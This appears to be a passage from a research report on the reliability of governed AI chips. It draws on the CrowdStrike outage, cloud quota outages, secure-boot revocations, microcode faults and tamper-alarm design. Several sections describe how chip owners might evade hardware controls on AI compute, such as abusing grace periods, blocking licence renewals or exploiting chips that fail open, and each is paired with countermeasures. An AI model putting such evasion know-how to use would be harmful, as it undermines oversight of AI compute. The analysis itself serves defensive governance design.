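Microsoft has pushed other security companies in the same direction. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a summit where it discussed safe deployment with them. It later made gradual, monitored updates a condition of its partner programme, according to SecurityWeek. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, told SecurityWeek that the company could stop signing the kernel drivers of a partner that ignored the rules. This would harm the partner, because its security product may depend on such a driver.

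Microsoft has also worked on moving security software out of the kernel and into user mode, where ordinary applications run. A crash there should stop the security product but leave the rest of the machine working. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a July 2025 private preview of the necessary tools. They became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*, which describes them only as reducing reliance on kernel components. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could run without a kernel driver.

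Anscombe, whom Geller quotes, thinks the outage would probably have been much less severe if Falcon had run in user mode. But Weston considers the choice between kernel and user mode a much smaller part of the problem than safe deployment, which can prevent outages in either mode. They disagree partly because they are addressing different things, since user mode reduces the harm to each machine and makes repairs easier, while staged deployment reduces the number of machines that receive the fault.

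Microsoft developed Quick Machine Recovery for machines that cannot start. After Windows repeatedly fails to start, the machine enters a separate recovery environment, where the tool can diagnose the problem and apply a repair without a technician's visit, according to a post by Microsoft. The tool first reached Windows 11 in an optional preview update, BetaNews' *Quick machine recovery* reports. All of Microsoft's new recovery tools were available by August 2026, according to the company's *Windows device recovery in 2026* (2026). They have not yet been tested in an outage on the scale of July 2024.

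### The lawsuits in 2026

CrowdStrike has won most of the court cases. In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by investors who said the company had misled them about its software. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that the investors had not adequately alleged a motive to mislead or severe recklessness. The investors did not appeal. Courts also dismissed several shareholder suits against the company's directors and officers.

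The same judge had dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision in May 2026. According to Computer Weekly, the passengers lost because a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. The case therefore offers little guidance on who should pay when a software update goes wrong.

Delta's suit is more relevant. The airline accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence and says that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the error. A Georgia judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, although CrowdStrike argued that its contract and state law capped any damages, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. The judge did not rule on whether Delta's account was true, but CrowdStrike's own technical findings make the claim about testing quite plausible. In June 2026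 the two sides were still gathering evidence.

United Airlines is suing the insurer Homesite, which it says refused to pay a $5 million share of its outage claim after all the other insurers had paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

### What carries over to governed chips

A ruleset is also configuration data, and Petrie and Aarne might require fewer signatures for small changes to it. CrowdStrike's bad file would probably have looked like such a change, because it filled in an existing field of an existing template and followed four similar releases that had gone well.

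The same thing could happen on a chip. Suppose a ruleset has a field for the country where a chip may run, and for two years the authority leaves it at "any". The first time the authority enters a specific country, every chip that loads the rule runs code that has never run outside a test. The value is within range and the signatures are valid, but the guarantee processor may still crash. Certifying its firmware would not rule this out unless the tests covered every field that a later ruleset might use.

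CrowdStrike loads Falcon's driver early in startup so that malicious software cannot get in first. For much the same reason, a guarantee processor must be working before the accelerator does anything. In both cases, the component best placed to resist tampering is also the hardest to repair when it fails.

Microsoft recommends that security software use a small kernel component to collect data and enforce decisions, but read content files and handle updates in user mode, where recovery is easier. A chip designer could similarly separate the code that interprets rules from the code that checks signatures and loads new rulesets. If the interpreter crashed, the chip would not run workloads but could still load a corrected ruleset.

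But moving code out of the privileged layer would help chips less than it helps Windows. When a security product crashes in user mode, the computer keeps running without full protection. An enforcing chip fails closed, so it would stop working until it was repaired, although moving the code would make the repair easier. Weston's case for staged deployment is therefore stronger for chips than for desktop computers.

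The outage is weaker evidence about faulty rules that do not crash anything. A Windows machine that keeps restarting is easy to notice, but a small canary group could run for days without a problem under a compute cap set a thousand times too low. A single famous case also cannot show how often bad updates happen, since CrowdStrike sends out content regularly and almost none of it makes the news.

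A bad ruleset might also spread more slowly than CrowdStrike's update did. Falcon fetched its content automatically, while in Aarne and Petrie's example an owner has up to three months to install an update. If owners installed it on different dates, the first would in effect test it for the rest. This protection would largely disappear if the authority demanded immediate installation, or if most large operators used the same tool to install updates automatically.

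Governed AI chips could be harder to repair than the Windows machines were, even though the chips sit together in data centres with technicians nearby. An administrator with the right key could delete the bad file from a Windows machine and restart it. A governed chip has to prevent its owner from deleting files this way, because deleting a rule is also the simplest way to evade it.

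## Outages of cloud quota and policy services

A licence authority for AI chips would have to decide, many times a day, whether particular machines may keep running. Large cloud companies already run similar services. When a customer's program sends Google Cloud a request to start a server, a policy service checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota, the maximum amount of a resource it may use. If the policy service breaks, legitimate requests fail even though the machines themselves work.

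Most of the public evidence about these failures comes from the operators' own reports. Customers' records confirm some of the timings, but outsiders can rarely check the technical explanations. Near misses tend to go unpublished. A faulty policy that a test caught, or that broke ten servers for a minute, would probably never appear in a report. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) credits the internet company Cloudflare with the most detailed public write-ups in the industry, but treats an incident's size as one reason even Cloudflare writes it up. The reports are therefore good evidence of how policy services fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

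### A policy with blank fields

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the program that checks requests to Google Cloud's APIs (the interfaces through which other software uses its services). Each region had its own copy of Service Control and its own policy database, but quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied every policy change to all regions almost instantly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full incident report.

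On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. Engineers released it region by region and saw no problems, because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none arrived during the rollout. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it processed the blank fields, and crashed again each time it restarted and read the same policy.

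This closely resembles what happened at CrowdStrike, where tested code also received new data that had skipped the staged release. CrowdStrike had published its analysis ten months earlier.

Google's engineers started work within two minutes, found the cause within ten, and had used the new code's off-switch everywhere within 40. Google's first statement, reported in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), put recovery at about two hours in most regions and three in us-central1, a large region. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025), a customer's own record, lists an outage of 2 hours 56 minutes that began within a minute of the start time Google gave.

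In us-central1, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the policy database they all used. They lacked randomised exponential backoff, a standard method of spreading out requests in which a program waits for a random time before retrying a failed request, and doubles the range of possible waits after each failure. Engineers therefore had to slow the restarts by hand and send some of the traffic to other databases.

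Service Control failed closed, though apparently nobody had chosen that. Requests failed because the program that had to approve them kept crashing. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* points out that servers that were already running largely kept going. The interlock in a flexHEG chip sits in the path of the computation, so a similar crash there would also stop jobs already in progress.

### A usage reading of zero

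Google's outage of 14 December 2020 took much longer to develop. Google uses an automated system to set storage quotas for its internal services based on how much they use. In October 2020, staff registered the User ID Service, which handles account logins, with a new quota system. They left parts of the old system in place, and these wrongly reported that the service was using no storage, according to the Google report quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020).

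A grace period on quota enforcement delayed the effect. When it ended, the automated system cut the service's quota, and its database could no longer record changes and soon became outdated. For security reasons, the User ID Service was deliberately designed to fail closed by rejecting requests when it detects outdated data, presumably because an old record might still accept a login that someone has since cancelled.

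The Interface's *Here is what caused the Google outage last week* (2020) reports that the outage lasted from 03:46 to 04:33 Pacific. During those 47 minutes, virtually all traffic that required a login returned errors, and Gmail, YouTube and many other services were unavailable. Google's safety checks against unintended quota changes did not cover a service that reported zero load. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* adds that the problem was clear as soon as the new quotas took effect.

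By then the wrong reading had existed for at least six weeks. The grace period had given Google plenty of time to find it, but it seems nothing prompted anyone to look.

### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and applies each website's security rules to incoming requests. On 18 November 2025 it had what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. The fault came from Bot Management, a system that scores how likely it is that each request came from a person or a program. The scoring model needs a file listing the traits to consider. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine.

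At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database behind this file. A query that had returned each trait once then began returning duplicates. The file grew beyond the 200 entries that the traffic software could load, and the software crashed.

The engineers were changing the database gradually, so at first only some parts of it produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept failing and recovering. This looked like an attack, and by coincidence Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down too. The team took more than two hours after the first errors to become confident that the file was the cause. They then sent out an older file, and most traffic had returned by 14:30. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) confirms the start time and the type of error from outside monitoring,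 but relies on Cloudflare's account of the cause.

Only the newer version of the traffic software crashed. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked many human visitors. A guarantee processor might similarly keep running with a corrupt ruleset and classify every job as forbidden. To the owner this would look much like a crash, but a monitoring system that only checked whether the processor was running would miss it.

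The outage of 5 December began with a measure to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular set of web-programming tools. Cloudflare's engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch for misbehaving rules. The kill switch used a system that reaches all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

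Cloudflare had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule. The software correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read the result that the rule would have produced, and failed. The error had been in the code for years. The resulting outage lasted 25 minutes and affected websites that carried about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned changes that it believes would have helped, but it had not finished them.

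An authority that governs chips would want a kill switch for bad rules too. It would rarely use the switch, so it would need to test the switch in advance on every type of rule it might have to withdraw.

### Later outages at Microsoft, Cloudflare and DENIC

On 8 December 2025, an outage affected Azure Resource Manager, which authorises requests to manage services on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Resource Manager uses a secret key to read its policies from a database. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), staff had mistakenly left automatic replacement of this key switched on. When the key changed, Resource Manager could not read its policies, and requests failed throughout Azure's separate cloud for China. About seven hours later, the same thing happened in the separate cloud for the US government. The two clouds used different keys with independent timers, but the keys dated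 from the same day in February. Engineers had discussed the danger to other clouds but did not understand the fault well enough to prevent the second outage.

Chip licences with a shared expiry date would carry the same risk.

On 2 February 2026, a recurring Microsoft job that turns off anonymous access to stored files acted on the wrong accounts, many of which held software that new virtual machines needed to download. Microsoft had introduced the job region by region, but an error in the data that selected its targets made the job change accounts in all regions within a short time. An operator's first account of an outage can be wrong even about simple facts such as when it began. Microsoft's preliminary review put the start at 19:46 UTC, but a copy of a later timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026), puts it at 18:03, which makes the outage 103 minutes longer.

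Cloudflare's next large outage came on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces it to a new clean-up task that was supposed to request a list of customers' internet address blocks awaiting deletion. The task sent the request with an empty value, so the database returned every block and the task began to delete them all. It worked through them in sequence and had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Surfing Complexity notes that the task was meant to improve reliability.

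With both Google's blank fields and its false zero, software treated a missing value as a real one. A ruleset format could guard against this by giving missing values no meaning, so that the signing software would reject an incomplete rule before anyone approved it.

The nearest parallel to a fleet of chips checking signatures is the outage of Germany's .de internet domain on 5 May 2026. The domain name system translates names such as example.de into network addresses, and its DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures to the answers. During a routine change of keys, DENIC, the organisation that runs .de, published invalid signatures. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes the effect on Cloudflare's resolver, a server that looks up names for users. The DNSSEC standard requires resolvers that check signatures to reject invalid ones, so Cloudflare's had to fail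 closed.

The resolver reduced the harm by reusing the many correct answers it had stored before the fault, even past their normal expiry, when it could not get valid new ones. The number of successful lookups therefore stayed fairly stable, although failures rose for about three hours as more stored answers expired. Cloudflare's engineers reduced the harm further at 22:17 UTC by turning off signature checking for .de. This left users open to forged answers, but the engineers thought that was better than no answer, since the failure was public and affected every resolver that checked signatures.

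A later entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes the most recent case, on 30 September 2026, which was caused by the end of a temporary restriction on updates to network gateways, the devices that connect customers' networks to Azure. Many gateways updated and restarted within a short time, and their requests for configuration overloaded a service that an earlier change had slowed down. Some gateways lost their connections, tried for about 30 minutes to fetch a configuration, and then went back to the last one known to work, which they had stored locally.

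| Outage | How fast it spread | Time to find the cause | Time to restore service | What happened to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2020 | Hit one worldwide login service | Problem clear at once | 47 min | Failed closed by design |
| Google, June 2025 | Seconds | 10 min | About 2 h; 3 h in us-central1 | Failed closed through a crash |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Seconds | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min for most traffic | Crashed, or gave wrong scores |
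| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | About 1 min | Under 25 min | 25 min | Failed closed through a crash |
| Microsoft, December 2025 (China) | All regions of that cloud | 1 h 47 min | 9 h 10 min | Failed closed without its policies |
| Microsoft, 2 February 2026 | All regions in a short time | 3 h 15 min | 12 h 2 min | Wrongly blocked access |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | A quarter of address blocks in 50 min | 50 min | 5 h 7 min | Wrongly withdrew addresses |
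| .de domain, May 2026 | About 3 h, as stored answers expired | – | 2 h 47 min at Cloudflare | Failed closed, apart from stored answers |
| Microsoft, 30 September 2026 | Region by region | 3 h 25 min | 5 h 45 min | Some gateways used old settings |

The figure of 5 hours 7 minutes for 20 February is based on Tuber and Trumic's timeline, although their summary gives a total of 6 hours 7 minutes.

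### Failing open, failing closed and keeping the old rule

After its 2025 outage, Google promised to rebuild Service Control in separate parts that fail open, so that a broken check no longer blocks requests. This does little harm when the check is a quota, since the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour or two. Failing open would be reckless for a login service because strangers could get into people's accounts, so Google's identity service was probably right to fail closed in 2020, even though that took Gmail down.

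Cloudflare also planned to fail open more often, but in May 2026 it announced that its systems now keep the last configuration known to work where possible, which it calls "fail stale" (Cloudflare, 2026). If no such configuration is available, the system fails open or closed, whichever is less harmful for that product.

If an AI chip failed open, it would run any job. This might be tolerable if the accident were short. At the H100's peak rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in three hours, or 0.2% of the 10^26 cap used as an example earlier. It would need 58 days without any check to reach the cap. But 100,000 chips would need less than six days, and an owner who knew that the chips failed open could keep them disconnected. Cloud companies have less reason to worry about this, because they own the machines that carry out the checks.

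### A grace period for governed chips

A chip that cannot renew its licence could keep its last valid permission for a fixed grace period. It would keep enforcing the old rules, including any cap, so an outage would not allow forbidden work. However, the authority would have to wait longer for a new restriction or a deliberate halt to take effect.

In the earlier example of a million chips with 90-day licences, a seven-day grace period would protect the same number of chips as renewing seven days early, and would delay a deliberate halt by just as long.

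One advantage of the grace period is that a chip entering it is a clear sign that something has gone wrong. The chip could warn its owner, and the authority could watch for an unusual number of chips in this state. Google's experience in 2020 suggests that these alarms matter as much as the length of the period. The warning should also name the check that failed. Neuteboom and colleagues admit that during the .de outage, a bug in Cloudflare's resolver caused it to report unreachable servers when the real problem was an invalid signature.

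An owner could abuse a grace period by blocking renewals. The chip should therefore not allow a second grace period until it receives a new valid licence, and should store the time used so that a restart does not reset it. With those limits, an owner could gain at most a few extra days under the old rules.

A faulty ruleset is harder to deal with. If the new rules had blank fields, the guarantee processor could reject them and keep using the old ones, as Cloudflare's systems now do with files they cannot read. It would have to keep the old rules until the new ones had loaded. An owner who disliked a new rule might then try to make it fail to load, so this fallback would need a time limit too. The fallback would not help with a cap in the wrong unit, because the chip would read that rule normally and treat it as its latest valid permission.

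### When every chip asks at once

Recovery can cause a second outage. After Microsoft restored access to its storage accounts in February 2026, a backlog of requests overwhelmed the service that gives Azure programs their identities. Engineers added capacity twice, but the requests overloaded the new servers both times. They then cut off all traffic to the servers, repaired them, and gradually let requests back in. This part of the recovery took about six hours.

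Automatic restarts can make an outage worse. On 29 September 2026, a surge of traffic hit a service in the Sweden Central region that supports Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. The service's servers could not open new connections to their database, so they failed a health check and restarted automatically. This left fewer servers to handle the same load, and more of them failed the check. The cycle ended only when Microsoft's engineers changed the health check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection.

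A licence service could face a far larger surge. Petrie's embedded off-switch would need about 23,000 licences a second even in normal use. If a faulty update restarted all the million chips in his estimate, their billion security blocks would request new licences at once. A service built for the normal rate would take 12 hours to issue them, even if no block repeated its request.

The authority could build a much larger service, or issue one licence for many blocks, which would weaken security somewhat. It could also require chips to use randomised backoff, but it would have to put this in the firmware before an outage, because it would have less control during one than the cloud companies had. Google and Microsoft could restart their own servers remotely and choose how quickly to do it. The chips would belong to other firms, each of which would want its own chips licensed first.

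## Boot revocations and microcode updates that broke working machines

The cloud companies could repair their policy services because the servers running them still started. Some updates change the programs and settings a machine needs before it can load an operating system. If one of these updates is faulty, the machine may not start, and then nobody can send it a correction over the network.

### Secure boot and revocation

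Secure boot lets a machine start only software with an accepted signature. Eclypsium's *There's a Hole in the Boot* explains that the firmware on PCs and servers keeps one list of programs and certificates (files that authenticate a signer's public key) that the machine accepts, and a second list of those it must refuse, even if their signatures are genuine. Adding an entry to the second list is called a revocation.

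Revocation is necessary because a program's signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the program. Without revocation, an attacker could replace a machine's current startup program with an older, flawed version, and the firmware would accept it.

Unlike most software updates, which are meant to keep a machine working as before, a revocation is meant to stop it from running something it used to run. A new rule for AI chips would often do the same. If the revocation arrives before the replacement software, the operating system won't load.

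In February 2020, Microsoft issued a narrow revocation to block an old, flawed version of Kaspersky Rescue Disk, a tool for starting and cleaning infected computers. Kaspersky had fixed the flaw six months earlier. According to Windows Latest's *Windows 10 cumulative update* (2020), the update clashed with Sure Start, HP's firmware protection. Eclypsium reports errors on several manufacturers' machines, including some that were bricked. Kaspersky said Microsoft had not consulted it about the changes. Microsoft withdrew the update and announced in *Security update for Windows 10* (2020) that it would not offer it again.

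### The BootHole repairs

In July 2020, the security company Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, the program that starts most Linux systems. GRUB2 reads its settings from a text file that usually has no signature. An attacker with administrator rights could use an overlong entry in this file to overwrite GRUB2's memory and run code before the operating system loaded. Almost every signed version of GRUB2 had the flaw.

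Linux suppliers released repairs on 29 July. Early the next morning, a customer reported that a fresh installation of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.2 hung after being updated and restarted. Red Hat's *RHSA-2020:3216 grub2 security update renders system unbootable* collects similar reports from users of HPE and Dell servers and users of CentOS, a free counterpart of Red Hat's system. The repair itself stopped these machines, before the old software had been revoked.

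The fault was in the shim, a small program signed by Microsoft that checks and starts GRUB2. CentOS preserves the explanation by Peter Jones, who wrote the fix. Jones had changed a routine that prints the contents of memory for debugging. The routine misread high memory addresses as negative numbers, which set a loop that should have run at most 15 times to run about 18 quintillion times. The routine ran the loop even when debugging was off.

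Whether a machine hung depended on where its firmware had placed the data in memory, so a test on a few models could easily miss the fault. There was also little time to test, since CentOS's change log dates the previous version of the shim to 25 July, four days before the release.

Turning off Secure Boot did not help, because the affected machines loaded the shim anyway. Red Hat's *System hangs after POST and the grub menu never loads* describes how to repair a machine by starting it from an installation disc, connecting it to the network, replacing the shim and restarting. Red Hat had a corrected shim ready on 1 August, about 57 hours after the first report. Meanwhile, some CentOS users could not find the older version to reinstall. One administrator copied the files from a second machine, which had missed the update mainly because the administrator distrusted new shims.

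The corrected shim caused a new problem. Owners can add their own keys to a machine so that it accepts extra drivers, the programs that operate particular devices. A user reported that after the correction Linux could no longer read these keys, so the driver for an Nvidia Quadro graphics card would not load and the machine did not finish starting up.

Ubuntu's repair had a different fault. It prevented some machines that used an older startup method without Secure Boot from booting, according to Ubuntu's *USN-4432-2* (2020), which corrected the fault on 4 August. These machines had the least to gain from the repair, since BootHole was a way to bypass Secure Boot.

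Even careful testing cannot cover every machine still in use. One user's 2009 Mac mini would not start with the corrected shim, and Red Hat's testers had no Mac mini to try it on. A later shim release hung one model of Fujitsu server, according to a customer's report to Red Hat.

Microsoft handled the BootHole revocations more cautiously than the Kaspersky one, first offering them for owners to install by hand. But blocking the flawed shims took 150 file fingerprints and three certificates, which used almost a third of the space set aside for revocations, according to Eclypsium's *Boothole How it Started How Its Going* (2021). A governed chip with a small protected memory could also run short of space for revocations.

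### Microsoft's revocation updates of 2022 and 2024

In August 2022, Microsoft sent Windows machines an update that blocked additional flawed startup programs. Some Windows 11 machines then required a BitLocker recovery key on the first or second restart. BitLocker can tie the key that unlocks the disk to a record of how the machine starts, including its Secure Boot settings. A legitimate revocation changes that record, much as tampering would.

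Owners needed the 48-digit recovery key to continue, and those who had lost it could be shut out of their data. On other machines, the revocation failed to install. Microsoft traces some of these failures to a BitLocker policy, and advised owners to suspend BitLocker for a restart or two while they installed the update. An update in March 2023, seven months later, fixed a more general installation error. Microsoft also lists updates dated 12 July 2022 and later as the remedy for the recovery prompts, so a test on fully updated machines might have found nothing wrong.

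By 2024 Microsoft was using Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes startup programs by version number instead of listing each file. Each program carries a security version, and a revocation raises the minimum version the machine accepts. Microsoft's August 2024 update raised the minimum for shims. On some dual-boot machines, where the owner chooses between Windows and Linux at startup, Linux then failed to start and displayed the message "Something has gone seriously wrong".

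Microsoft's update was supposed to skip any dual-boot computer, according to heise online's *Microsoft solves dual-boot problems with Windows and Linux*. Neowin's *Microsoft confirms August Patch Tuesday updates break dual-boot in Windows* reports that it failed to recognise some customised setups.

According to Ubuntu's *SBAT self-check failed*, the revocation covered every shim older than version 15.8. If Secure Boot was on, it affected existing dual-boot installations of every Ubuntu release except 24.04 LTS. It also affected people trying to install Ubuntu on an updated Windows machine. Computers that ran only Ubuntu never received the Windows update, so they kept working. Owners could turn off Secure Boot, start Linux, delete the new minimum shim version and install a newer shim. Microsoft's fix took nine months, according to Neowin's *Linux Windows 11 dual boot to finally play well*.

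Microsoft was right to revoke the old shims, which had known flaws, but it made a mistake in choosing which machines would get the revocation. An authority that exempted hospitals or weather services from a rule for AI chips would also have to select the right machines. If it identified exempt chips by their usual configuration, an unusual but legitimate installation could lose its exemption even if nobody changed the rule.

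### A revocation that has taken more than three years

Microsoft has moved much more slowly on CVE-2023-24932, the catalogue number of a flaw used by the BlackLotus bootkit. A bootkit is malicious software that loads before the operating system. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes a repair in four steps:

1. Add a certificate issued in 2023 to the list of accepted signers.
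2. Install a Windows startup program signed under that certificate.
3. Revoke the 2011 certificate that covers all the older startup programs.
4. Raise the minimum version recorded in the firmware, so that the machine refuses older programs signed under the new certificate too.

Microsoft links the steps so that owners cannot carry them out in the wrong order. It does not apply the revocation by default, and it tells organisations to test one machine of each type first, because an owner who keeps using Secure Boot cannot undo the revocation. Even reformatting the disk does not remove it, because the revocation list is in the firmware.

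The first optional fixes came out in May 2023. Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice before it makes the revocation compulsory, and by June 2026 it had not set a date.

The wait has exposed many problems. Some virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) running on VMware's software fail to start after the repair. HP machines with Sure Start need new firmware first. Microsoft blocks the repair on many Arm-based machines because of faults in Qualcomm's firmware, and machines with Symantec's disk encryption cannot install it either. If the update had been compulsory in 2023, several of these problems could have caused outages.

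Recovery can go wrong too. If an owner resets Secure Boot to factory defaults after the repair, an older machine loses the 2023 certificate and won't run its new startup program. The owner can restore the certificate by running a Microsoft repair tool from a USB drive. Governed chips with a permanent baseline ruleset could have a similar problem if years of updates had left the rest of their software incompatible with it.

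Because of this caution, machines whose owners have not opted in remain open to a known attack. Microsoft can tolerate that more easily because the attacker first needs administrator rights or physical access. An authority that had just learned of a dangerous use of AI chips would find it much harder to wait three years.

### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates dated from 2011, and the first expired on 24 June 2026. All four had expired by late October, according to Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026). Machines without the 2023 replacements kept starting but stopped receiving security fixes for the startup software. Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026) adds that these machines would no longer receive new revocations.

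Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reports that in July Microsoft blocked the Secure Boot certificate update on some devices where it was failing. Some older devices may be unable to install the new certificate because their manufacturers no longer supply updates. In September, Tittel (2026), in *Post Patch Tuesday Secure Boot Cleanup*, was still advising people to check Secure Boot after each monthly update and repair it where necessary.

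These failures did little immediate harm because a machine with an expired certificate still starts. An expired licence would lock or restrict a flexHEG chip, so a licence authority would face a more serious version of the problem. Microsoft had years to prepare for a known date, and some Windows machines still did not get the new certificate in time.

A designer could copy the Windows arrangement: once a signing certificate expired, the chip would accept no new rules but would still enforce its current ones. This could let an owner keep the old rules indefinitely, so it would suit a maintenance deadline better than a limit on dangerous work.

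### Microcode and the Intel cases

Microcode is the built-in program that breaks some of a processor's instructions into simpler internal steps. Manufacturers can correct some faults in a finished processor by changing its microcode. On Intel's processors, the change disappears when the power goes off, so the motherboard's firmware or the operating system loads it each time the machine starts.

In January 2018, Intel distributed new microcode against Spectre, a flaw that lets one program infer another's secrets from how the processor executes instructions it guesses will be needed. Some machines then began restarting unexpectedly. Intel confirmed the problem on its Haswell and Broadwell processors, then found similar behaviour on several older and newer generations. On 22 January it told computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the current versions of the microcode.

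Microsoft then released a Windows update that disabled the protection relying on the new microcode. Going back to the old microcode was simple if the operating system had loaded the new version, because the processor kept no copy. If a manufacturer had built it into the motherboard's firmware, the owner had to install older firmware. The restarts were intermittent, so a machine could pass a short test and fail later. Every machine that went back was exposed again to one form of Spectre until Intel issued corrected microcode.

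In 2024, Intel found that the microcode in some 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors had been requesting too high a voltage, which physically damaged them and made them unstable. It released corrections from August, but warned that these could only prevent damage, so processors that had already deteriorated needed replacing. Intel extended the warranty by two years.

A ruleset that only permits or refuses work should not damage a chip in this way. Firmware that also sets voltages or controls cooling could, and withdrawing the faulty version would not repair the damaged chips.

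### Persistence, varied machines and restarts

All of these updates went to ordinary computers, so they are only indirect evidence about data-centre accelerators. But accelerators also run firmware, and the designs for governed chips would add startup checks and minimum-version requirements like those that caused problems in these cases.

A change stored in hardware can remain after the software is replaced. Eclypsium warns that recovery discs may stop working after a revocation, and that a replacement computer may arrive with newer revocations than the old one and fail to start the existing system. A data centre could have the same problem with spare accelerators. If the manufacturer shipped them with a higher minimum version, they might be unable to load the ruleset used by the rest of the cluster. Operators would need to update their spares and repair tools along with the working chips.

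Accelerators in one large cluster are probably more alike than the world's PCs, so a test on a few chips would better represent the rest, but a fault that the test missed would affect more of them. The differences would mainly be in the host servers, their firmware and the update history. Red Hat's hang and the BitLocker prompts both depended on such differences.

Faults that appear only at restart can make an update look safer than it is. Suppose an authority sends new firmware to a canary group of 10,000 chips that each restart once every 30 days, on evenly spread dates (invented figures). After two days, only about 670 of them will have run the new startup code. The other 9,330 will look healthy whether or not they can start again. If the authority judged the test a success and updated a million chips, a regional power cut could expose the fault on every updated chip in the area at once.

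The authority can avoid this by requiring every canary chip to restart, preferably after a complete loss of power, before it counts as healthy. Some flexHEG designs would make this easier, because their chips power off and on before each new workload. Long training runs would still delay the test, and operators would be reluctant to interrupt them. The authority might have to pay for idle chips or reserve some for testing to get enough restarts before the wider release.

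## False and provoked tamper alarms: evidence from secure hardware

Faulty boot updates did not damage most machines, and their owners could get them working again once they had the right software. A tamper alarm might leave a governed chip beyond repair. The alarm is meant to make the chip useless to an intruder, and a false alarm would do this even if nobody had tampered with the chip.

The closest working devices to governed AI chips are hardware security modules (HSMs), small tamper-resistant computers that store and use cryptographic keys. Their makers have decades of experience with secure enclosures. HSM manuals describe what can set off an alarm by accident, but give much less information about how often this happens.

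### How an enclosure detects tampering

Many enclosures have a thin conducting track folded back and forth through the walls. Damage to a wall changes the track's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge), which a circuit measures. In the systems that *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes, a monitor compares the readings with a reference and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, abnormal voltage, temperature and how fast the temperature changes.

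Someone has to set a limit on how much the readings can differ before the alarm goes off. A tighter limit catches more intrusions but also causes more false alarms, because harmless changes in the surroundings shift the readings too. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a "dilemma".

Petrie and Aarne suggest letting any one of several sensors trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot get in by disabling just one. Each sensor then adds to the chip's risk of a false alarm. If a chip had 20 sensors, each with an independent 0.005% chance of a false alarm per year (invented figures), the chip's yearly chance would be about 0.1%. Requiring two sensors to agree would make false alarms much rarer, but it could miss real attacks that disturb only one.

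Accelerators are a harder case than HSMs because they produce much more heat. Petrie and Aarne put the power of Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 watts, about 50 times the maximum for the IBM security card discussed below. Cooling and fast data links also have to cross the enclosure's boundary (*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024). Petrie and Aarne's ideas include passing air through a metal foam monitored by radio sensors, or sealing the coolant inside and exchanging heat at the wall. Either way, the sensors would sit close to a large heat source whose output varies with the workload.

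### What an alarm does

A tamper-evident enclosure only shows that someone has interfered with it. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough for checking past work, provided inspectors can visit. The enclosure could rely on seals and cameras, and probably needs no battery. A false alarm leads to an inspection, but the chip keeps running.

A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to tampering immediately, usually by erasing the secret keys. It needs a battery, because without one an intruder could switch off the sensors by unplugging the device. A chip that has lost its keys can no longer sign evidence about its work, but it might still compute. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a permanent response, such as blowing fuses on the chip, when the rules must restrict how the chip is used in the future.

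Another design uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), in which the device calculates its key from electrical measurements of its enclosure whenever it needs the key. Tiny manufacturing differences give each enclosure its own measurements. Damage to the enclosure changes them, so the device can no longer calculate the right key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends exploring PUFs because they need no battery to protect a device that is switched off. Petrie and Aarne warn that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. They also note that if the key protects only the chip's firmware, one leaked copy of that firmware could unlock many chips.

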